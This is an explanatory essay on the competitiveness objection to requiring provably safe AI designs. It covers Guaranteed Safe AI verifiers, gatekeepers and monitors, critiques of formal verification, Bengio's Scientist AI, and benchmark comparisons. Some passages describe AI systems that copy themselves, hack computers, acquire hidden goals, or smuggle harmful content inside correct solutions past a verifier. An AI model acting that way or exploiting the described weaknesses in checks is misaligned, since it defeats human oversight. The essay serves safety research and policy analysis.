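# The competitiveness objection to replacing deep learning with assurable AI designs

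## What is demanded and what the objection says

Most of the artificial intelligence in public use, including chatbots, runs on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting billions of numbers until the output fits a large body of data. Some researchers hold that nobody will ever be able to show such systems are safe enough for the powers they are gaining, and that developers should have to use designs whose safety they can demonstrate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, is the best known of these researchers. Critics usually reply with the competitiveness objection. They say that the demonstrably safe designs can do far less and that no company will switch to them by choice. They add that a law forcing the switch would either halt one country's industry while its rivals carried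 on, or go unenforced.

### A lift, built two ways

An engineer writes the controller for a lift in an eight-storey building as a short list of rules, only one of which acts at a time. The motor may start only if the doors are shut. The doors may open only if the motor is off and the car is level with a floor. Every other rule stops the motor, shuts the doors, or leaves both alone.

The owner wants to know that the car will never move with its doors open. Written precisely, that requirement is a *specification*, a statement of what a system must or must not do. It holds at switch-on, when the doors are shut and the motor is off. If it holds at one moment, no rule can break it at the next, because the only rule that starts the motor requires the doors to be shut, and the only rule that opens the doors requires the motor to be off. So it holds at every later moment too. Alternatively, a computer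 can quickly check all 23,040 combinations of 15 positions (eight floors and the seven gaps between them), two door states, three motor states and 256 patterns of lit call buttons.

Either way, the owner now has a *safety guarantee*, which is a proof, or in other cases a proven bound on a probability, that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. This proof assumes that the door sensor reads correctly and that the brake holds. An explicit description of the surroundings like this one is called a *world model*. If the sensor sticks, the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't cover harms that nobody wrote down, such as a scarf caught in the doors. *Formal verification* means producing proofs of this kind by machine-checked mathematics, and an *assurable design* is a system built so that its structure can provide evidence of its safety.

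A rival firm controls its lift with a *trained network*. It records a million journeys, adds a camera to count the people waiting in the lobby, and adjusts the network's parameters until its commands keep waiting times short. This lift may well have shorter waiting times than the first one, but no line in the network corresponds to "start only if the doors are shut". If the network never starts the motor at the wrong moment, all its parameters together produce that behaviour. An inspector cannot test every case, because even a small camera picture has more possible values than any computer could run through.

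That leaves testing. Suppose a million test journeys pass without a fault. A standard statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is three in a million. A lift that makes 1,000 journeys a day could stay within that limit and still move with its doors open about once a year. Even this weak bound holds only while daily service resembles the tests.

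As a compromise, the firm can also keep its network and put a small hand-written interlock between the network and the machinery. Much of the later argument depends on this option. The interlock passes on one command at a time, and it blocks any command to start the motor unless the doors are shut and any command to open the doors unless the motor is off. The short proof then holds again, whatever the network computes. Such an interlock is a *gatekeeper*, a checked component that lets a more capable system's output through only if it meets the specification. It works here because the requirement fits in one line and the interlock needs only the readings from two sensors, one on the doors and one on the motor.

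### Russell's contrast and his rule

Russell made the same distinction in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, which his Berkeley centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). For most of the field's history, he wrote, researchers broke intelligence down into parts, worked out each part mathematically and then assembled them, much as aeronautical and nuclear engineers do. They could usually tell in advance whether a design change would help. End-to-end training displaced this approach over the following decade. Developers now take a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters and make quintillions of small adjustments until it performs well on the data. He calls the result a black box because its makers can look at the internals but largely cannot understand them.

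Russell's slides in *Safe AI* (2023) list the parts he has in mind: perception, an estimate of the current state, a body of knowledge, reasoning, learning, deliberation over possible futures, and plans. The matching slide for deep learning shows only the input, the behaviour and the name of the optimisation procedure. *Analyzable methods*, such as search, planning, probabilistic modelling and rules, are techniques whose workings a person can inspect and reason about.

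The line between deep learning and assurable designs is less clear than the slides suggest. Russell gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the world Go champion in 2017, as an example of a mixture. It explores a tree of possible moves in the traditional way, but uses neural networks to choose the branches and judge the positions. His group also showed that an average human player can beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an odd but legal style. This is evidence against deep learning, as he says, but those programs also combine a neural network with search, so one readable part is not enough to make a whole system assurable.

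Russell proposes a law modelled on the rules in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where the provider has to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he told the senators. This is a *burden-of-proof rule*, and it would allow a trained network if the developer could show that it met the criteria. The rule amounts to a demand for other designs only if one also claims that nobody can show this. It also doesn't specify what kind of evidence is enough. Drug makers win approval with clinical trials, which can succeed even when nobody quite knows how the drug works, and such trials are very different evidence from the lift proof.

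Russell acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that pose an existential risk. Nor could a legislature prescribe a safe template, as regulators do with standard reactor designs, because the necessary technical understanding did not exist. For the time being, Russell asked only for licences for providers, a mandatory shutdown mechanism, and the removal from the market of any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people. Russell expected provably safe AI to come "eventually", and governments could mandate it then. An objection to banning neural networks immediately does not apply to this position.

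### Three demands

People who call for assurable AI ask for different things, at very different prices.

The most sweeping demand is to stop building on trained networks. Russell came close to it in the testimony. Language models learn by imitating people, so they may pick up human goals that no one can inspect, and he saw no obvious solution short of giving up the idea that such models, in their present form, are a good route to general-purpose AI. He added that this was unlikely to happen soon, with billions of dollars a month going into them. He would replace them with what he calls "well-founded AI", built from components with a definite logical or probabilistic meaning, so that the properties of the whole follow from the parts and how they fit together. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile by the foundation behind his fellowship, puts probabilistic programming at the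 centre of this work. In that technique, the programmer writes a model of the world that includes chance events, and the computer works out what the observed facts imply. The title of a London Futurists podcast episode with him, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, summarises his position. He had not softened it much by July 2025, when he told Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, that AI which people can trust to act safely is "the only technology that has value".

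Under a milder demand, developers can keep trained networks but must check their outputs. The lift's interlock is a small example. In the testimony, Russell proposed a large one based on an existing technique called proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it is safe and the hardware checks the proof before running the program. He wants to replace machines that run whatever is not known to be malicious with "machines that run nothing unless it's known to be safe". It doesn't matter who or what wrote the program, so a trained network could have written it. He conceded that the switch would take a huge effort and that the technique is not widely used. A later research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, extends the idea from software to AI systems acting in the world.

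The narrowest demand is to keep trained networks out of certain uses. Russell suggested barring AI from the nuclear launch chain, since both the United States and China had said it should have no part in launch decisions, and he reported that many AI researchers want a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. OpenAI already advised its customers to avoid high-stakes uses. Russell gave the company credit for this but pointed out that advice leaves the burden on users, many of whom may care little about risks to other people. A ban of this kind would not affect ordinary chatbots, and the losses from it would depend almost entirely on how many uses it covered.

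### Assurance cost and the "alignment tax"

*Assurance cost* is the performance, computing, money or time given up to get a safety guarantee. The nearest established term is "alignment tax" or "safety tax", alignment being the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A primary source is *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), a map of the field's problems posted from a conference talk. In a comment under the post, the researcher Rohin Shah explains the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano sees two ways to deal with it. People can find ways to pay the tax, or researchers can lower it, for example by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align.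 Russell's programme depends on the second approach working. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* says that at zero tax nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, and at the maximum the safe system has lost all its performance.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing the safer model needs to match the unsafe one. If the safer model always has to produce two answers and keep the better, the performance tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that includes the first answer, which the unsafe model also has to produce.) He also estimated the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human ratings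 to follow instructions. His rough guess was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost.

Some measured taxes are even negative. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* quotes a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of small models but raised those of two larger ones on some tests. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and calls the old prediction of a significant tax increasingly unlikely. These results are real, but they concern a method that carries no guarantee. Human feedback reduces the frequency of bad answers, "although not to zero", as Russell put it. The tax for requiring a proof is a separate quantity and could be far higher.

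### The premises of the objection

Christiano had made the case for competitiveness two years before his talk, in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), which addressed fellow researchers rather than lawmakers. He wrote that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one has to give up. He wants the resources *c*(*R*) that a project spends on alignment to grow more slowly than its total resources *R*, so that *c*(*R*)/*R* falls towards zero. If *c* is the square root of *R*, a project with 100 units spends 10% of them on alignment and one with 10,000 units spends 1%. A method that forbids developers some useful technique generally fails this test. He also considered making a model reliable by understanding its structure, which is close to what Russell wants, and judged a solution of that kind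 that met his standards "almost (but not completely) hopeless".

Turned against a legal requirement, the argument needs three premises, and each can fail while the others stand:

- *Capability:* assurable designs can do much less than trained networks.
- *Adoption:* developers who compete with one another will not accept the loss.
- *Enforcement:* no rule could make them accept it.

The direct evidence on capability is the *capability gap*, the difference in measured performance between an analyzable method and a trained network on the same task. It has to be measured for each task, since a gap that is small for lifts may be enormous for translation. Christiano warned that it is easy to see that a restriction makes a method uncompetitive, but very hard to see by how much. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. In 2023 Russell could still cite multi-digit addition as something language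 models got wrong. For general-purpose work, there is no assurable system to compare with a trained network, so the objection has to rely more on theoretical argument. When the demand is for checked outputs, the relevant measure is the effort of writing specifications and proving that outputs meet them, rather than the capability gap.

The evidence on adoption comes from how developers and their customers behave. Leike thought that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them, and that even 10% might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch. He noted that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 came out with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely used, though he allowed that the products differed in other ways. He also reported that people preferred a version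 of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so customers will accept a much smaller model if its better behaviour helps them. Whether they will pay for safety that protects strangers is a harder question, and evidence on it should come from industries that are already held accountable for accidents.

Someone who shares Russell's "so be it" can grant both of those premises and keep the rule, since they only describe what it would sacrifice. Enforcement is different, because a rule that binds nobody provides no safety. One worry is that the rule would bind only one country. Christiano feared that a less prudent competitor might overtake a nation that handicapped its own AI industry out of caution. The other worry is that the rule would not hold even at home. Russell agrees that policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible, and looks to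 hardware instead, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of safety, and did not call coordination hopeless. He argued that it gets harder as the loss grows, so a smaller capability gap would weaken this premise too. Some of the evidence is historical. It includes the record of *technology-forcing regulation*, in which lawmakers set standards that existing products cannot meet so that industry must develop ones that can. It also includes states' record of holding one another to agreements that required them to give something up.

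## Arguments over whether designs with guarantees can do general work

On the capability premise, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest theoretical case that guarantees need not make AI less useful. Its seventeen authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They describe a family of designs that could plausibly provide quantitative safety guarantees while "remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They offer no measurements of competitiveness, so that claim depends on whether the designs could work in the domains that matter.

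### World model, specification and verifier

In this framework, a capable AI system only proposes outputs, such as a plan for running a power grid. The plan takes effect only if a verifier can prove, relative to the world model, that it meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is acceptably low. The lift's interlock only had to check commands, but checking a rule about consequences, such as "no hospital loses power", also requires a model of lines, loads and weather.

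Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The table shows selected levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0), or a trained black-box simulator (1) | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4), or none because the requirement holds in every possible world (5) |
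| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' impressions (1), or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties (3), or logic in which neural networks supply some concepts (4) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) or standard tests (2) | Automated searches for failures (4–5), or methods that would cover every input given unlimited time (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or the same with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

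The hand-written rule for the lift is a level 3 specification, and its short proof puts the verifier at level 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and hiring people to attack a chatbot before release ranks near the bottom of that scale. A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another, so even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator is only as good as the simulator. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, because errors in what the model observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions.

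The framework doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI at its core. If the verifier and the world model establish that an output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the network that proposed it. The framework is therefore a version of the demand for checked outputs, and developers can still use trained networks. Several of the paper's examples depend on such networks, including language models that translate code and deep networks that handle perception in a self-driving car. Developers do have to give up any output that the verifier cannot approve.

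Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons to expect a modest assurance cost. First, a world can be much simpler than the skill of acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, and the verifier needs only those rules, whereas a program that plays well is far more complicated. Second, the cost spreads over time. If a world model and specification cost *F* to write and each new AI system costs *v* to check, then the average cost over *k* systems is *F*/*k* + *v*, which falls towards *v* as *k* grows. A developer who relies on testing must repeat most of the tests for every new system. The second argument works well for a power grid, whose physics stays the same when a better AI system comes out, but less well for a general assistant, because people keep finding new uses for it.

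They also answer the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This conclusion is hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve and needs a model that people can audit.

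### How far a proof carries when the model may be wrong

The paper allows for errors in the world model, and a footnote shows how they affect a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps, relative to a world model that is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The probability that the model is right is at least 1 − *e* for one step, (1 − *e*)² for two steps, and (1 − *e*)ⁿ for the whole run. The real system should therefore meet the specification with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

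If the chance of error per step, *e*, is one in a million and the number of steps, *n*, is a million, the proof supports only about 37% confidence, because 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.37. At one step per second, a million steps take less than twelve days. For 99% confidence over the same run, *e* would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The 37% is a lower bound. The system may do much better, since the model may be wrong about something harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Over a thousand steps the bound is 99.9%, and the authors suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. But over a thousand such periods in a row, the bound falls back to 37%. Splitting the run helps only if something between the periods, such as a monitor, catches the model's errors and corrects them or hands control to a backup. The authors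 recommend both a monitor and a backup, and over long runs much of the safety would have to come from them.

### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification is deduction from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Dickson expects five limits to follow from this.

The first is that proofs cover symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could guarantee that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of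 it.

Next, he argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person, one would have to simulate years of interaction between the virus and the body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The effects of a chatbot's answer are no easier to predict, since nobody knows in advance who will read it or what they will do with it. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions, and scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

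Dickson's fourth limit is that AI will help with writing proofs but much less with modelling and specification, where he thinks most of the difficulty lies. His last is that buyers cannot easily tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes, which is even harder with a chatbot on a distant server. He expects verification to make cars and drones safer, and he wants it for the code that runs power plants. He rejects only the hope of strong guarantees against the largest AI threats.

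A few weeks later, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argued that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he says he likes formal verification. He thinks the three-part framework only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches reality. He also doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He considers it unstable to build AI only as a tool that answers questions, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best action, written as commands to a robot.

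He later made a sharper criticism in a comment on a defence of the framework. He wrote that advocates argue for its feasibility by describing it as suited to well-understood closed domains, which exclude natural language, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He granted that these claims often come from different people. He also called the agenda vaporware, though he said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. His criticism matters for any legal requirement, because a rule justified by the dangers of general AI but workable only in closed domains would in effect prohibit AI outside them.

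### Ammann's replies

He was commenting on Nora Ammann's defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann, a contributing author of the framework paper, claims only that the approach deserves serious investment and does not promise success or "100% safety".

Ammann answers that a world model can be true without being exact. It need not predict an exact temperature if it can correctly bound the temperature below 50, and it doesn't need a complete record of the starting conditions. This answers most of Dickson's point about measurement. It also weakens his first limit, because the proof is still about a model, but the model allows for what nobody knows. His point about complexity still stands, because someone has to find bounds that are both true and tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds, in his comment, called the claim that this is feasible "risible". Ammann's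 example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, with three extra springs standing in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot shows that a rough model can support skilled play, but a guarantee needs more than that, and Ammann herself says the simplification has no certified error bound.

Dickson had said that advocates mostly want failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that one can also prove, for example, that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of overheating. She is right about the proposal, since the framework's published definition includes such bounds. But Dickson had also said that guaranteeing a 1% chance of producing a pathogen is much less interesting than guaranteeing that it never happens, and Ammann's reply doesn't change that.

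In response to the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, she describes a design with two controllers. The advanced controller runs as long as a simpler, trusted one could still return the system to safety. The verifier has to check only a couple of steps ahead, and the trusted controller takes over if those steps would lead to a state from which the system could not recover. This is a good answer where there is a safe state to return to, as when a car can pull over, but advice can't be recalled once a reader has followed it. Hatfield-Dodds thought that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The 37% calculation shows why one would want both monitoring and a guarantee, though it also suggests that "guaranteed" overstates the assurance.

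A highly capable system might also hide something harmful inside a correct solution. Ammann would require it to prove that its solution is the only one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for problems with a single right solution, but most design problems and almost all writing tasks have many. She would therefore also accept a looser cap on how much information the choice of solution can carry.

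She largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a large model, but says the guarantees do not concern those parameters. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, made the same point in a comment. He said the AI can use any method to find a solution, but must submit it with a proof, which a gatekeeper can check with little computation. "There is no need to eliminate machine learning!" he wrote. This answers the objection about parameters and the claim that explicit software can't compete, at least for designs that only check outputs. It does not address the difficulty of writing the world model and the specification.

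Ammann counts on AI assistants for that work, to help experts draft models and find gaps in them. The evidence so far is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, reports that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance. The only approach already in production was monitoring during operation, which gave guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, is more optimistic, citing recent work in which systems learn a simplified world model and can measure how far it departs from the original. For now, Dickson's doubts about specification look better supported than his doubts about measurement.

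Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine. She acknowledges that this answers Dickson only if buyers can trust the hardware.

### How much work a guarantee could cover

Ammann's largest concession is that she doesn't consider the framework promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits domains that have a solid scientific basis and aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research and development. Many narrow applications, all built by the same process, could still add up to wide coverage. She therefore accepts the feasibility half of Hatfield-Dodds's charge. She answers the half about importance by arguing that secure software, power and water systems would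 limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That would be valuable, but it would not make the general-purpose system itself safer.

Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work the proposal would cover if it amounts to using powerful AI only for tasks where people can formally verify the result. None of the replies gave an estimate. Ammann had said only that more domains are suitable than one might think at first sight. Some supporters argue that enormous economic growth would be possible without giving everyone direct access to a general-purpose system, if people agree on specifications for many narrow uses. They may be right, but without an estimate nobody can say whether a universal requirement would eliminate a tenth of AI's value or most of it.

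The fraction also depends on how strict the check is. In the dispute over DNA synthesis, three proposals make the check progressively easier but turn away progressively more legitimate work. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson attacked this version, although a reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Ammann would check whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. That is far easier than simulating a body, but on its own it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and it would miss the route Dickson mentions, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Omohundro would have the machine accept only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. In principle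 a gatekeeper could do that today, but a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board.

Two recent theoretical papers suggest that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that a verifier that judges systems only by their behaviour on a limited set of cases either never approves anything or rejects some safe system. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more broadly that the limits on verification are fundamental and not just practical. Neither result shows that the framework is unworkable. The lift proof worked from the controller's rules and not from a sample of its behaviour, and a gatekeeper can be useful without approving every safe output. The theorems do not settle the practical question of how many safe outputs it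 would reject.

### Two positions in between

Bengio has also proposed his own design, called Scientist AI, which keeps the neural network but changes what developers train it to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that has no goals and takes no actions. Its developers fix a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. One proposed use is as a research tool for safely building still more capable AI. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

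LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case. Like Russell, LawZero's researchers worry that a model trained to imitate people may pick up unintended goals, and they see the same danger in rewarding it for answers that people approve of. Their predictor instead learns to estimate how probable statements are. It treats "someone claimed X" as a different fact from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The researchers argue that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers and nothing in the training encourages that.

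This approach could reach the natural-language work that Ammann leaves out, since nobody has to write a formal definition of harm for every conversation. But the assurance covers the training process, not each output, and it holds only if a real network meets the conditions. Hatfield-Dodds's loop is a problem here too, because a user could turn the predictor's answers into actions. LawZero assigns actions to separate code that people can audit and adds a guardrail that withholds risky answers, but these measures protect only those who keep the guardrail in place.

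TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio said a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He therefore hopes that a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero started with far less than that would cost, $30 million according to TRT World and $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In an interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledged that most leading laboratories still bet on autonomous agents because they bring immediate profits and cost less. So even a sound safety case would not answer the objection that laboratories will not adopt such designs.

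In 2023, the AI company Conjecture proposed another compromise, called Cognitive Emulation. Systems would work through problems in roughly the steps a person would take, with small black-box parts and known limits on what the whole system can do. Conjecture argued that people have long experience of making human-level systems safe and useful. One reader replied that companies racing to build dangerous AI are evidence against this, and another that food and medicine have at least become much safer since Victorian times.

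Conjecture said at the outset that it would share few technical details, because most others were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. It does not appear to have published a comparison between a system of this kind and a leading trained network, so outsiders can judge little beyond the idea. The design is also meant to stay within the human range of ability, so even if it worked perfectly, trained networks would outperform it on every task where they outperform people.

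## Measured performance of analyzable methods against trained networks

A few tasks have published scores for both an analyzable method and a trained network on the same problems, and the capability gap varies widely by task. Trained networks now lead by more than 80 percentage points on one set of puzzles. In weather forecasting, their errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller, and in formal planning the two approaches perform almost equally well.

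### Coloured-grid puzzles

The most useful record comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language, and each has its own rule, so a system doesn't get very far by memory alone. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

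Analyzable methods led at first. The winner of the first public contest in 2020 used brute-force search over a library of hand-crafted operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later version of the benchmark. This kind of program tries sequences of simple steps, such as cropping or mirroring a grid, and keeps any sequence that reproduces all the examples. A person can read the sequence and see what rule it applies. The winner solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that no deep-learning entry got above 1%.

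The table continues the series with figures from that report, its successor *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), and the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. The tests use two hidden sets of 100 puzzles, one for contests and one for commercial models.

| Date | System | How it works | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner ("icecuber") | Hand-built search | Contest | 20% |
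| 2024 | Best single brute-force entry | Hand-built search | Contest | 40% |
| 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's entry | Language model writes programs, computer tests them | Commercial | 43% |
| 2024 | Contest winner ("the ARChitects") | Network retrained on each puzzle's examples | Contest | 53.5% |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | Trained network with long reasoning | Commercial | 76% to 88% |
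| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | Trained network | Commercial | 98.5% |

The 2020 program scores 17.0% on the commercial set, so the gap on the same set is now about 81 points. The gap from the best brute-force entry of 2024 is about 58 points, though that comparison mixes the two sets.

Greenblatt's hybrid had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. The system ran them on the puzzle's examples, and GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising failures. Chollet and colleagues judged at the time that search guided by a network did not decisively beat brute force given the same amount of computing. The leaderboard Greenblatt entered allowed up to $10,000 of computing per entry, whereas the contest allowed about $10, so his three-point lead over brute force is weak evidence that guided search is better.

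A hybrid's answer is still a program that a person can inspect and a computer can check against the examples. The 2024 contest winner, in the next row of the table, produced no such program, which is the change that matters to anyone who wants readable designs. It retrained its network on each puzzle and then predicted the finished grid directly. The o3 preview scored much higher, but its better result cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

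Chollet's group built the next version, ARC-AGI-2, partly because exhaustive search had solved so many of the old puzzles. In May 2025 the 2020 program scored 1.6% on it and the best trained network scored 3.0%. The designers treat anything below 5% as noise, so the difference was not meaningful. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest reached 24%, again by retraining a network during the test. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, which widened the gap to 94 points in eighteen months. Part of that gap comes from the design of the test, since its makers chose puzzles that defeat brute force, and the program that scored 1.6% was written for the 2020 contest.

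### Open-ended work

Several newer tests have no analyzable contender. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that METR's November 2026 update puts the time horizon of the leading models at about one working week, doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

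No search program, rule system or probabilistic model appears to have posted a comparable score on any of these. All the results ARC Prize lists from June to November 2026 come from AI developers' trained models, but this is weak evidence because the page mainly records commercial releases. A better reason to think no such system has done so is that the mathematics problems and METR's tasks are given as written instructions, which an analyzable system would have to understand before it could start. Even Ammann, who defends Guaranteed Safe AI, expects little from that approach on open natural language.

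High scores on such tests overstate what trained networks can do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's time horizons are much longer than the research tasks that models can complete inside OpenAI and Google. He attributes the gap to a selection effect, because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier. Both findings mean that a country would lose less by giving up trained networks, but the alternatives still have no measured score.

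The newest puzzle results also make the two kinds of system harder to separate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% through a plain interface and 99.9% when it could use memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. In its notes, the model wrote down the game's mechanics as compact logical rules. In a separate setup where it could run code, it built search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

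Those programs are analyzable methods, but a trained network wrote them. Requiring that outputs be checked would still allow this approach, while banning trained networks would not. The games are an undemanding test because they are deterministic and have closed goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Chess

Chess gives a cleaner comparison because the two methods did the same job inside the same program. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, searches through possible moves and scores how good each resulting position looks. Until 2020 it computed the score from chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned over many test games. Its developers then added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions.

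Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, published in August 2020, reported that the network was more than 80 Elo points ahead. A player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. An 80-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%, and a 250-point lead gives about 81%.

The next full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, mainly because of the network, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers expected it to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost in a match against the previous version. By August 2023 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points behind the network, and the developers deleted it, according to the project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

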